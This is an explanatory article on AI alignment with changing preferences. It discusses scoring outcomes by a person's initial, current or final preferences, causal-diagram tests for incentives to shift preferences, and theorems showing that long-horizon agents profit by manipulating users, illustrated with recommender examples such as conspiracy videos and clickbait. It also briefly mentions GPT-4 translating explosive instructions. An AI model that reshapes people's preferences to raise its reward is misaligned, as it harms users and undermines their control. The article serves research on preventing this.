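# Evaluating outcomes by a person's initial, current or future preferences in agent design

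## What does it mean to score an outcome by someone's preferences at a given time?

An artificial agent that acts for a person has to rank possible futures, usually by that person's preferences. Designers mostly treat these preferences as fixed. They learn one description of them and build an agent to satisfy it. But preferences change, and an agent that deals with someone every day may help change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food.

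Both instructions come from Alice, and getting better at satisfying preferences would not help the assistant determine which to follow. Its designer has to choose whether to score outcomes by the preferences Alice had when she set the assistant up, the ones she has now as she asks for a burger, or the ones she will have after eating it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that an agent fitted to a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent that person's longer-term commitments, and that where preferences take shape through interaction, the agent helps produce the signals it optimises.

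### States, actions and the preference parameter

Researchers usually model such an agent with a Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action, which together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The planning horizon, H, is the number of steps over which the agent adds up rewards.

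To model Alice, Carroll and colleagues add a preference parameter, θ, which represents whatever in a person's mind determines how they rate outcomes. The result is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has states, actions and a set of possible values of θ. Its transition rule gives the joint probability of the next state and next θ, given the current state, current θ and action. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same event can receive different rewards under different values of θ.

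The notation here comes from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, where the parameter θ belongs to a computer program. Here θ describes a person's preferences, and R(S_t; θ) is the number that a person with those preferences gives to S_t, the situation at step t. The preferences and the situation can come from different times. Alice can have a view this morning about what she should eat on Friday, even if she will want something else when Friday comes. Her preferences are θ_0 at deployment, θ_k when the agent makes a decision at step k, and θ_t when the outcome at step t arrives.

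### Three objectives

An initial-preference agent scores the whole future by the preferences Alice had at deployment:

Σ R(S_t; θ_0), over all steps t

The attraction is that later changes in Alice drop out of the formula. A future-preference agent scores each outcome by the preferences she has when it happens, on the thought that whoever lives through a moment should judge it:

Σ R(S_t; θ_t), over all steps t

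That is the real-time version. There is also a final version, in which her preferences at the end of the whole course of events, θ_H, judge everything that led up to them. The case for it is that people often see more clearly in retrospect:

Σ R(S_t; θ_H), over all steps t

A current-preference agent, deciding at step k, scores everything still to come by the preferences Alice has at that step, and does the sum afresh when she changes:

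Σ R(S_t; θ_k), over later steps t > k

Scores based on initial, current and future preferences can differ widely even when the agent has no effect on Alice's preferences. Suppose the assistant orders her dinner on three evenings. On the first two, Alice is health-minded and rates a salad at 2 and a burger at −3. By the third, her preferences have changed, and she rates a salad at −1 and a burger at 2.

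| Dinners | Initial | Real-time | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad, salad, salad | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Salad, salad, burger | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Burger, burger, burger | −9 | −4 | 6 |

Each column has a different winner. Only the real-time column adds together ratings Alice made under different preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that this sum assumes that ratings made at different times share a common scale, which is contested. Scoring by her final preferences requires the same assumption when the agent's actions affect which preferences Alice ends up with, because it then compares totals produced by different values of θ.

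The current-preference agent has no column because it has no single score for the three evenings. On the first evening, it ranks the rows as an initial-preference agent would and plans to order salad every night. On the third, it considers only the remaining dinner, finds that Alice now prefers the burger, and orders it. Its orders match the best row of the real-time column, but only because the dinners don't affect one another. When today's action affects a later evening or Alice's later preferences, the current-preference and real-time designs can act differently.

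Carroll and colleagues discuss the current-preference design in an appendix, as a form of replanning, rather than among the eight objectives they compare. An agent can plan H steps and carry out the whole plan, or it can replan after every action, each time looking H steps ahead and taking only the first action of the best plan. These methods can lead to different behavior even when preferences never change. In their example, an agent can stay put for a steady reward or leave for a larger one-time reward, after which it earns nothing. With one fixed plan, it stays until the last step and then leaves. If it replans with a horizon of two or more steps, it stays forever, because the best time to leave is always the last step of the current plan, and each new plan moves that step later. A current-preference agent replans in this way and also uses the latest θ each time.

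### Whose rating, and whose later actions

To score a future, the agent has to predict it, including its own later actions. So a designer who has the agent score futures by the person's present preferences must also decide which preferences the agent should expect those later actions to serve.

Suppose that on Monday the assistant buys groceries for the week, and Alice wants healthy dinners through Sunday. If her preferences change on Friday, the assistant will then serve her new preferences, and the remaining vegetables will rot. This is an example of time-inconsistency (TI), which means making plans that one later abandons because the standard of evaluation has changed. A TI-ignoring agent and a TI-considering agent both rate outcomes by Monday's preferences, but they expect different outcomes. The TI-ignoring agent buys for the full week because it plans as if its later actions would still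 serve Monday's preferences. The TI-considering agent foresees that its later actions will serve Alice's later preferences, so it might buy less or try to make her preferences less likely to change.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish these two decisions, which are easy to confuse. Replacing θ_t by θ_k in the sum changes the agent's utility function. A separate "outcome principle" determines whether S_t results from actions that are best by θ_k, or from actions that are best by each successive parameter from θ_k up to the step before t. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) drew an earlier form of this distinction in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, which studies agents that can rewrite their own goals or decision rules. A "realistic" prediction there draws each later action from the policy then in force, while an "ignorant" one draws them all from the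 original policy. In both papers the goals that change are the agent's own, whereas here they belong to Alice, who also acts in the world herself, and this difference could matter a good deal.

Initial- and future-preference agents face this second decision differently. Their formulas give each complete course of events a single total that doesn't depend on which step the agent has reached, so the agent tries to raise the same total with its later actions as with its earlier ones. A future-preference agent still has to predict how θ will change.

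### Why adding θ to the state settles nothing

Someone used to standard reinforcement learning may suspect that this is only a difference in notation. Alice's θ is a fact about the world like any other, so they might put it in the state and let a single reward function depend on it.

Carroll and colleagues reply that adding the person's preferences, θ, to the state either assumes an objective without saying so or leaves the choice of objective open. The reward for a step could depend on θ before the step, θ after it, or both. The most obvious reading, "rate each step by the θ of that step", is the same as the real-time objective, and nobody has argued for it yet. If the designer doesn't specify how the reward depends on θ, someone still has to decide.

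They also prove a result that makes the same point from the other direction. Take any rule U that gives one number to each complete course of events, changes in θ included. Now build an ordinary decision process as follows:

- the state carries the full history so far;
- the reward is zero at every step except the last;
- the last reward is whatever U gives to the completed history.

A policy is optimal in this new process exactly when it was optimal under U in the old one. Initial, real-time and final scoring can therefore all be written as ordinary problems with a single fixed reward, so the construction gives no reason to prefer one over the others. The real-time objective needs only the present θ in the state and no history, which may be why it is easily taken for the default.

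Folding θ into the state also tends to hide ratings that apply preferences from one time to a state at another. For example, a person whom nobody is manipulating now can object to a future in which they are happily manipulated, and R(S_t; θ) can represent that objection when θ and the state come from different times. However, the reward functions in this formalism rate only states and actions, not changes from one θ to another, so they can only indirectly represent a wish by Alice not to become someone who no longer cares about her health. Carroll and colleagues list this among the limitations of their model.

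### Changes that are not changes of preference

Alice's request for fast food doesn't necessarily mean that her preferences changed. Her doctor may have given her the all-clear, so she values her health as much as before but has learned that a burger is less of a risk to it. She may also have skipped lunch, or it may be her birthday, and she would always have made an exception for birthdays.

Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, distinguish changes that come from learning something about the world from fundamental ones, in which what a person wants shifts without any new information about something they already wanted. Their opening example is a child who hoped to be a firefighter and now prefers to work as a tax accountant. This could be either kind of change, depending on whether the child learned something about the two jobs or came to want different things from life.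 They believe that fundamental change occurs, but acknowledge the older view that only our information ever changes. They also treat preferences as mental states that compare alternatives and guide choice. Many economists instead use "preference" as shorthand for patterns of choice, which makes the two kinds of change much harder to tell apart, since hunger and new information alter choices too.

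A rough test of whether θ has changed is whether the same θ could explain the new rating if the state included more information. Under a fixed θ, the same meal can have a different rating on birthdays if the state includes the date, and breakfast can have a low rating just after breakfast if the state includes what the person has eaten. Carroll and colleagues think it is reasonable to mostly exclude satiation, passing bodily urges and changes of belief from θ, but their formalism does not require this.

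In practice, it is hard to separate a person's preferences from their beliefs and mistakes, because θ is only as accurate as the method that measures it. A person's reward function is defined informally as whatever the best available learning technique outputs when run on that person at that moment. Such techniques infer from clicks on clickbait that a person likes it, and can infer from a weak chess player's blunders that the player intends to lose. Anything the technique fails to separate out stays in θ, so an agent that deceives someone may appear to have changed their preferences when it changed only their beliefs. One remedy is to score outcomes by how the person would rate them if their beliefs were correct, but this requires someone to decide what counts as correct.

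Data on people's moral judgements show the same difficulty. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes participants whose judgements shifted between sessions. In two groups, the models of people's choices came to use fewer features of the cases and had lower entropy, roughly meaning that the choices became less random. A designer has reason to discount the later answers if these people had stopped weighing all the information in front of them, but the later answers are the better guide if they had worked out what mattered to them.

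### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The main example in Carroll and colleagues has only two values of θ, natural Bob and influenced Bob. At each step, a system either does nothing or influences Bob by exposing him to conspiracy theories, for example through videos. The outside world has a single state, so only Bob's mind varies. He starts as natural Bob. Whatever his current state, he becomes influenced Bob at the next step if the system influences him and natural Bob if it does nothing.

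| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's rating | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's rating | −100 | 100 |

The preferences in each row apply regardless of which version of Bob exists at the time. Natural Bob doesn't want conspiracy videos even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants them even if he stops being one. No policy is best under both sets of preferences, and Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous.

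Two conventions affect any calculation. Real-time scoring uses the preferences Bob has when the system acts, so a video that converts natural Bob scores −100. Because the ratings here apply to the action itself, a current-preference agent's sum includes the step at which it acts.

The authors chose the numbers as plausible answers from a person in each frame of mind, and the disagreement between the rows depends on them. The same numbers also describe a second example, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana off the couch. Diana dislikes the nudges when tired and wants them when energised. The two problems are mathematically identical, so nothing in the table can justify treating them differently, yet many people would want the trainer to act and the video system not to.

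### Causing a change, gaining by it, intending it

An agent can change a person without gaining anything by it. Judging whether the agent caused a change requires a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues use a policy of doing nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probability distribution over the whole sequence of values that θ takes, compared with inaction. Bob stays natural throughout under inaction, so one early video is enough to count as influence.

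An agent has an incentive to shift a person's preferences if it can change them and the change itself raises its score. This is the two-part test that Everitt and colleagues give for what they call an instrumental goal. Carroll and colleagues define "incentive" more broadly: an objective creates one whenever every policy that is best by that objective influences the person, for whatever reason. They give the example of an agent that earns reward only for acting at random. If random behaviour happens to shift someone's preferences, there is an incentive under this definition, although the shift adds nothing to the score. They include side effects because these can do harm too. The narrower definition is the useful one for asking what an agent stands to gain.

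Intention concerns the reasons behind a particular choice. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative action would become just as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to bring about that outcome. The paper gives the example of a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys someone else's car in the process. He would have had no reason to light the fire if the payout had been certain anyway, so he intended to collect the money. He knew the car would burn, but he did not intend that, because he would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway.

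The test also applies to Alice. In the second half of her story, training has rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Suppose those worries would fade whatever the assistant did. If it would then be rewarded just as much for leaving the subject alone, it soothed her to make her worries fade, and so intended that change. If soothing her would still earn more reward, perhaps because she rates kind words highly when she hears them, the change may have been only a side effect.

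## How can a causal diagram show that an agent gains by changing someone's preferences?

Soothing Alice can raise the assistant's score by changing what she wants, or directly, because she likes being soothed. A causal influence diagram is a graph of such routes from an agent's action to its score, and a simple test on the graph can rule out that the agent gains by changing what a person wants.

### Nodes and arrows

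The diagrams have three types of node. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, represent choices the agent makes. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, represent quantities the agent tries to maximize. Chance nodes, usually circles, represent everything else in the model, such as the weather or a person's opinions.

An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the variable at its tail may directly affect the one at its head. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent observes the variable at the tail before choosing. The arrows never form a loop, so if two variables affect each other over time, as a person's reading and opinions do, each gets a new node at each step. For example, Alice's preferences today and tomorrow are two nodes, θ_0 and θ_1.

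The graph doesn't show how large the effects are. To calculate them, the modeller has to add a function for each chance and utility node that gives its value in terms of the nodes with arrows into it and some random noise. The graph and functions together are called a structural causal influence model. Adding the agent's policy determines the probability distribution of every node. Many models can share one graph, which limits what the graph alone can show. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies this formalism to the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

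### A recommender that earns clicks

In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey, Langlois and colleagues use the example of a system that chooses posts to show to a user and tries to get as many clicks as it can. The diagram has five nodes:

- The user's original opinions are a chance node with no arrows into it.
- A model of those opinions is another chance node, with an arrow from the original opinions.
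- The posts shown are the decision. An information link runs to them from the model, because the system can consult the model but can't observe the opinions themselves.
- The user's influenced opinions are what the user thinks after reading the posts. They have arrows from the original opinions and from the posts.
- Clicks are the utility node, with arrows from the posts and from the influenced opinions.

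Two paths lead from the decision to the clicks. The direct path, posts → clicks, exists because people click on posts that already interest them. Along the other path, posts → influenced opinions → clicks, the system changes what the user thinks, which leads the user to click more.

### The test

*Agent Incentives* calls the thing to look for an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one over a variable X if its score would be different were it able to set X separately from the other effects of its decision. To check this, take an agent that acts optimally and record its expected score. Then keep its decision as it is, but give X the value it would have had under some other decision, d. Writing U for the total score and X_d for that substituted value, the agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy,

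E[U with X replaced by X_d] ≠ E[U]

where both expectations are conditional on what the agent observed before deciding. When X is a person's preferences, this is a formal version of an incentive to shift preferences.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the user starts with moderate opinions, a balanced feed leaves them moderate, and a one-sided feed hardens them. The daily clicks are:

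| | Moderate opinions | Hardened opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced feed | 5 | 2 |
| One-sided feed | 4 | 9 |

The best policy is to show the one-sided feed, which hardens the user's opinions and earns 9 clicks. If the user saw the same feed but had the opinions they would have had after a balanced one, it would earn only 4 clicks, so the system has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions. The one-sided feed is worth showing only because it hardens those opinions.

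A designer rarely has every number in the table that this calculation needs, but the graphical test uses only the diagram's arrows. *Agent Incentives* proves that, in a diagram with one decision, an instrumental control incentive over X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

Soundness means that a missing path rules out the incentive in every model with that graph. The proof, which *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) also gives, has two cases. If no path runs from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent does, so replacing X with X_d changes nothing. If no path runs from X to the utility, the replacement may change X but can't change the utility. The two expectations are therefore equal in both cases, whatever the functions are.

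Completeness means that if there is such a path, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. The proof constructs one in which the agent chooses 0 or 1, each node along the path copies the node before it, and everything else is constant. The score then equals the agent's choice, so the best choice is 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under 0, the score would drop to 0.

Even with completeness, a model can have the path without the incentive. Suppose the one-sided feed earned 9 clicks and the balanced feed 5, whatever the user's opinions were. The same graph would still be valid, since an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. The system would still show the one-sided feed and the user's opinions would still harden, but the hardening would add nothing to the score. So if the graph is right, a missing path rules out the incentive, but finding out whether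 an existing path creates one requires looking at the numbers.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if its decision can affect the variable and the variable can affect its utility. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Mr Jones would like to control the weather for the sake of his grass, but his decisions don't affect the weather. The weather has "value of control", but Mr Jones has no instrumental control incentive over it. The same is true of the user's original opinions. The recommender might earn more clicks from someone who had always held hardened opinions, but nothing it shows now can change what the user thought before.

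The same test works for intention. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend to cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, and that any graph with such a path has some model in which the agent does intend the outcome. But intention concerns why the agent chose the policy it did, whereas an instrumental control incentive concerns whether an optimal agent would gain or lose if it could control the variable separately.

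### Cutting the path

The designer of the recommender can't do much about the arrow from posts to opinions, because reading changes people. But the designer chooses what the score is, and so can decide whether there is an arrow from opinions to the score.

*Agent Incentives* therefore replaces clicks with predicted clicks, which depend on the posts and on the model of the user's original opinions. The posts still affect the user's later opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the score, so the system has no incentive to change them. In the example above, if the model correctly describes the user as moderate, the balanced feed scores 5 and the one-sided feed 4, so the system shows the balanced feed. It still has an instrumental control incentive over predicted clicks, so it gains by finding posts that the user would like.

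The redesign is close to an initial-preference agent because it uses the opinions the user had at the start to evaluate outcomes. Actual clicks depend on the user's opinions at the time of clicking, which may have changed, so the original design resembles a real-time future-preference agent.

A lot depends on how the designer fits the predictor. If the data are clicks from people who have been reading one-sided posts for weeks, the predictions will include the effect of their hardened opinions, and one-sided posts will score well again. Using data on posts that people saw singly would avoid much of this. But if the designer also refits the predictor every month, the opinions the system influences this month will affect next month's predictor, and so next month's score. A system that optimises over several months can then raise its score by changing people's opinions.

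The relevant graph shows the score the agent learns to maximise. After the redesign, the user's changed opinions still affect real clicks, but those clicks no longer count towards that score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) makes this point about its own method, which keeps the original reward but trains the agent as if its actions could not affect the person's preferences.

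### What the diagram has to get right

A graph that fits the data can still have its arrows in the wrong direction. Suppose the designer knows only which posts each user saw, what they clicked and what they thought afterwards. Hardened opinions may have led to more clicks, or clicking may have hardened the opinions, and either graph could fit the same records. In the second graph, opinions come after clicks and no path runs through them to the score, so the test would rule out an incentive to change opinions that exists if the first graph is correct. To tell which graph is correct, the designer would need an experiment or some other knowledge of how people behave.

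Missing arrows are just as serious. Farquhar and colleagues note that work on agents that tamper with their own reward often assumes that the reward specification can't directly affect the rest of the world. That may be reasonable for a computer program. But Alice's preferences affect what she buys, so an assistant that changes them also changes what is in her fridge. Even an initial-preference agent evaluates the fridge's contents. A diagram without an arrow from her preferences to her conduct would hide this effect.

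The designer must also fix the set of variables before running the test. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* describes a recommender that can raise engagement by influencing the user's mood as well as their preferences. If the diagram has no node for mood, the direct arrow from posts to clicks hides that effect. A test for incentives to change preferences also won't detect manipulation that leaves them unchanged. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a recommender can show comedy, drama or addictive content, and the user watches anything that is addictive or matches their taste. Their taste never changes, so no path runs through it, and the system has no incentive to change it. Yet showing addictive content all the time is one of the system's two best policies.

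The theorem also covers only one decision, while an assistant makes thousands. We can treat the choice of a whole policy as the single decision, which Ward and colleagues consider enough for many problems. We can also analyse each action separately, with an assumption about what the agent will do later. *MONA* (2025), which concerns a training method with short-sighted optimisation, applies the theorem this way. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have a control incentive over every state and reward that comes after its action, while an agent trained with MONA has one only over the state and rewards that follow directly from it. The assumption about later actions needs care when an agent plans by the person's present preferences, because those preferences may have changed by the time it acts again.

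Finally, the test describes an agent that is optimal for the stated objective, but trained systems may have learned something else. In the video game CoinRun, the player has to reach a coin, which is normally at the far end of the level. A diagram of the training set-up has a path from the agent's actions through the coin to its reward. But when researchers put the coin directly in front of a trained agent, it carried on to the end of the level, because it had learned to go there rather than to the coin.

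Ward and colleagues use this case to illustrate a behavioural test of intention that doesn't require knowing the agent's goal. An experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent behaves differently. The CoinRun agent didn't, so collecting the coin was not by itself its reason for acting. Agents trained with coins in many different places did, so they had intended to get the coin. To apply this test to preferences, an experimenter would have to make the person's preferences shift regardless of what the agent did, which is feasible with simulated people but hard to imagine with real ones.

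The behavioural test can also mislead. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look dangerous, but the test, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

### When influence is only a side effect

The user's opinions can still change after the path is removed. In the redesigned recommender, suppose that this user, while still moderate, would click on 6 one-sided posts and only 5 balanced ones. The system shows the one-sided feed because it suits the user's original taste, and the user's opinions still harden. The system has no instrumental control incentive over those opinions because it gains nothing from the hardening.

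Carroll and colleagues' broader definition counts side effects. Under it, there is an incentive to influence this user, because they would have stayed moderate under inaction and the only optimal policy hardens them. A graph alone is not enough to apply this definition, because one also needs to know what the optimal policies do and to choose a version of inaction. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* has a similar broad category, the impact incentive, which covers influence whether it is useful to the agent or only a side effect.

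The choice between the definitions depends largely on how harmful side effects are likely to be. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the control incentive makes an agent safe only if the thing it affects is "stable", meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to do it much harm. Their example is a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. But they describe proving stability as an open challenge, and acknowledge that an agent with no incentive to affect preferences could still do so systematically if those preferences are statistically related to its score. Carroll and colleagues reply that many real settings don't appear stable, citing the simulated recommender in Farquhar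 and colleagues' own paper. That seems a good reason for people affected by the agent to count side effects.

The narrower definition covers some cases that the broader one does not. In a two-step version of the example of Bob and the conspiracy videos, with real-time scoring, doing nothing twice earns 10 + 10 = 20. Showing a video twice earns −100 + 100 = 0, and the two mixed policies earn even less. The best policy is to do nothing, so Bob's preferences develop exactly as they would under inaction, and there is no incentive for influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition.

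But if Bob could become influenced Bob without the first video, the system would earn 10 for doing nothing at the first step and 100 for a video at the second, or 110 in total. It therefore has an instrumental control incentive over Bob's preferences at the second step, and it leaves them unchanged only because showing the first video would sacrifice too much reward. If it found a way to change them that sacrificed less, it would use it.

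## What does an agent do if it scores outcomes by the preferences the person will then have?

In the two-step example, the video system left Bob alone only because it had too little time to make up for what it would lose by converting him. It was following the real-time objective, which a designer could have good reasons to choose.

If Alice loses her taste for salad between Monday and Friday, she won't enjoy a Friday dinner of salad chosen to suit her Monday preferences. Fulfilling an old ambition can also turn out badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A real-time agent doesn't push him to become a poet, because his unhappiness would count against the plan at every step.

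The argument for using a person's final preferences is that they draw on more experience. Someone halfway through a hard course may resent it but be glad of it a year later. Carroll and colleagues cite L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, who hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off "as judged by themselves" afterwards. Diana's personal trainer passes this test because Diana is glad of the nudges once she has energy.

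Both arguments are strongest when the agent does not influence the later preferences. In the example of the three dinners, Alice's preferences changed on their own, and the real-time agent ordered what she wanted each evening. An agent that can affect θ can also raise its score by changing θ.

### The route through later preferences

Under real-time scoring, an action at step t can affect θ_{t+1}, which determines the rating R(S_{t+1}; θ_{t+1}). If the change lasts, it affects every later rating too. Under final scoring, the node θ_H has an arrow into every step's score, including the scores of steps that came before the agent changed anything.

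Whenever the agent's actions can affect the person's preferences, a path runs from the decision through those preferences to the score, so by the graphical test the agent may have an incentive to shift them. The designer of the recommender removed that path by scoring predicted clicks. Here the designer can't remove it without giving up the objective, because a future-preference objective requires the arrow from later preferences to the score. In the self-modification literature, agents that evaluate the future by their own later goals are called "hedonistic".

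### Bob over more steps

Suppose the system shows Bob a conspiracy video at every one of H steps. Natural Bob rates the first at −100, and influenced Bob rates each of the others at 100. The real-time total is

−100 + 100(H − 1)

while doing nothing throughout earns 10H. Under final scoring, influenced Bob rates all the videos, including the first, so constant influence earns 100H. Doing nothing still earns 10H, because Bob stays natural to the end.

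| Steps | Do nothing, either version | Always show videos, real-time | Always show videos, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

Under real-time scoring, influence scores lower than the best alternative over two steps, but over three or more it scores higher than any mixture of videos and inaction. The agent then does best to start influencing the person immediately, because each step of delay replaces a rating of 100 with a rating of 10.

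The real-time total counts natural Bob's objection only once. Compared with inaction, converting him lowers the total by 110 at the first step, because he rates the video −100 and would have rated inaction 10. It then raises the total by 90 at every later step. If he rated the video −1,000 instead, the system would still convert him given thirteen steps. Any fixed objection, however large, only increases the number of steps needed for influence to produce the higher total.

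One might reply that if Bob really minds becoming a conspiracy theorist, his objection should grow with the time he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, because natural Bob would be setting his rating to outweigh influenced Bob's. Influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings, natural Bob could lower his further, and the exchange would never settle.

In the final version, the objection no longer counts. Even with a single step, influencing Bob scores 100 and not influencing him scores 10, because the video changes his preferences and is then scored by the new ones, which favor it. Natural Bob's −100 would enter the total only if he were still natural at the end, and the system can prevent that. So the better the system is at changing people, the less their earlier preferences restrain it.

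### When both versions of the person object

A defender of real-time scoring might accept the result for Bob. Influenced Bob does want the videos, after all, and he is around for longer. A second example from Carroll and colleagues is harder to accept. As with Bob, influence produces the changed preferences at the next step and inaction restores the original ones, but the ratings are different:

| | Do nothing | Influence |
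|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | 5 | 0 |
| Changed preferences | 25 | 20 |

Both versions of the person each prefer inaction by 5 points. But over ten steps, a real-time agent influences the person nine times and does nothing at the last step, earning 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, compared with 50 for leaving the person alone.

With the same numbers, a final-preference agent does nothing for nine steps, as the person wishes, and then influences the person at the last one. The changed preferences now apply to all ten steps, and the first nine score higher under them than under the original preferences. The total is 9 × 25 + 20 = 245.

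Subtracting 20 from both of the changed person's ratings would not change their preferences between policies, but it would make the two rows identical, and neither agent would then have a reason to interfere. The incentive therefore comes entirely from the level of the ratings, which the person's choices between actions don't reveal.

That difference in level could be real. The changed person might be much happier, which would give someone who cares most about happiness a reason to side with the agent. Carroll and colleagues consider this and would still defer to the person, whose two sets of preferences agree. The agent would also gain just as much if the person had only become more generous with ratings.

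### A theorem about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that the pattern in Bob's case holds more widely. Their theorem concerns real-time scoring in a finite, deterministic world where the person has one of two sets of preferences, θ_0 at the start and θ′ after a change. The change is irreversible and happens only if the agent takes a particular action in a particular state it can reach.

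The theorem compares long-run averages. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns over an endless future, starting from state s and preferences θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) × (real-time total over the first h steps), as h → ∞

Let s_0 be the starting state and s′ the state just after the change. Suppose that, for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π_0, s_0, θ_0) > ε

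where the maximum is over all policies π_0 that never cause the change. In words, some policy earns more per step in the long run after the change than any policy earns without it. Then, for every sufficiently long horizon, all the policies that are best by real-time scoring cause the change.

The proof builds a policy that beats leaving the person alone. The policy takes the shortest route to the state where the change is possible, causes the change, and then acts like π, or like a deterministic version of π that does at least as well. In a finite deterministic world, such a policy eventually returns to a combination of state and preferences it has met before and then repeats the same loop, so its long-run average score is the average around that loop. The steps leading up to the change may score very badly, but the total loss from them is fixed, so dividing it by h gives an amount that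 shrinks to zero as h grows.

The new policy's long-run average is therefore higher than that of any policy that leaves the person alone, by more than ε. For each of those policies, the new policy's total is ahead by more than εh at every horizon h beyond some threshold. Beyond the longest of these thresholds, no policy that leaves the person alone can be best. This step of the proof assumes that there are finitely many policies, which is true only of policies that ignore how many steps remain. The conclusion also holds without that restriction, because in a finite deterministic world, taking the remaining steps into account can raise the total by no more than a fixed amount.

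The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be. A rough estimate is the one-off loss from the change divided by the gain per step afterwards, which for Bob is 110/90, or a little over one step after the first. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover Bob's example, because he recovers when the system does nothing. If his conversion were permanent, the two averages would be 100 and 10, and the theorem would apply.

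Real people have more than two possible sets of preferences, and no single action changes their preferences with certainty or forever. So the theorem can't predict what a given assistant will do. But it does show that the danger arises when the changed person would be easier to please in the long run, whether or not the change is good for them or acceptable to them beforehand.

### Whether a shorter horizon helps

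An obvious response is to make the agent plan less far ahead. The extreme case is the one-step, or myopic, objective, under which the agent chooses each action to maximise only the next reward, rated by the preferences the person has as it acts:

R(S_t; θ_t), for the current step t alone

A myopic system leaves natural Bob alone because it compares only the immediate rewards, 10 and −100. Steep discounting has a similar effect. If the system runs forever but multiplies each reward by a factor γ, less than 1, for every step of delay, influencing Bob yields more discounted reward only when γ is above 0.55. Designers commonly use values above 0.9, so they would have to discount much more steeply than usual to prevent this.

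Earlier researchers disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. Some recommended them, some gave examples of one-step agents that influence people, and some found that longer horizons removed certain kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three things that the horizon affects.

A shorter horizon reduces an agent's influence in two ways. First, it rules out slow kinds of influence. If it takes twenty steps to teach someone a difficult idea, or to wear down their resistance to a bad one, an agent trained on ten-step episodes can't carry out the plan and won't discover it. Second, a shorter horizon can remove the incentive to influence someone. A system with two steps can convert Bob but lowers its score by doing so, while a third step makes converting him worthwhile.

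But a short horizon can also leave out the later costs of influence, as in the example of clickbait. A recommender can show a user either news or misleading headlines. The headlines get more engagement at first, but they leave the user disillusioned with the recommendations. Here are some invented ratings:

| | News | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | 5 | 7 |
| Disillusioned user | 1 | 0 |

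Suppose that clickbait makes the user disillusioned at the next step and that news restores their trust. The one-step agent shows a trusting user clickbait, which scores 7, then shows the disillusioned user news, which scores 1, and repeats. Its total over ten steps is 40, compared with 50 for showing news every time. A ten-step planner gets 52 by showing news for nine steps and clickbait on the last. An agent with a horizon of two or more that replans after every action never reaches its last planned step, so it shows news forever.

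The one-step agent gains nothing from disillusioning the user, and doing so lowers its later scores. It rates each item by the preferences the user already has, so later preferences cannot affect the reward it is maximising, and the harm is a side effect. Shortening the horizon here removes the agent's incentive to change preferences but does not make it careful about changing them.

The final version doesn't get even that benefit, because it rates each action by the preferences that result from it. At a horizon of one, an action can still raise its rating by changing the person's preferences, which is why the agent shows Bob the video with only one step to go.

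As the horizon lengthens, the best choice can also switch between influence and doing nothing more than once. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. An agent with a one-step horizon can't cause the change. With two to five steps it can, but it would score lower than by doing nothing. Influence is best for horizons from 6 to 15 steps and stops being best at 16. They also build a contrived case in which influence is best for every odd horizon and never for an even one. The theorem doesn't apply to that case because the two long-run averages are equal.

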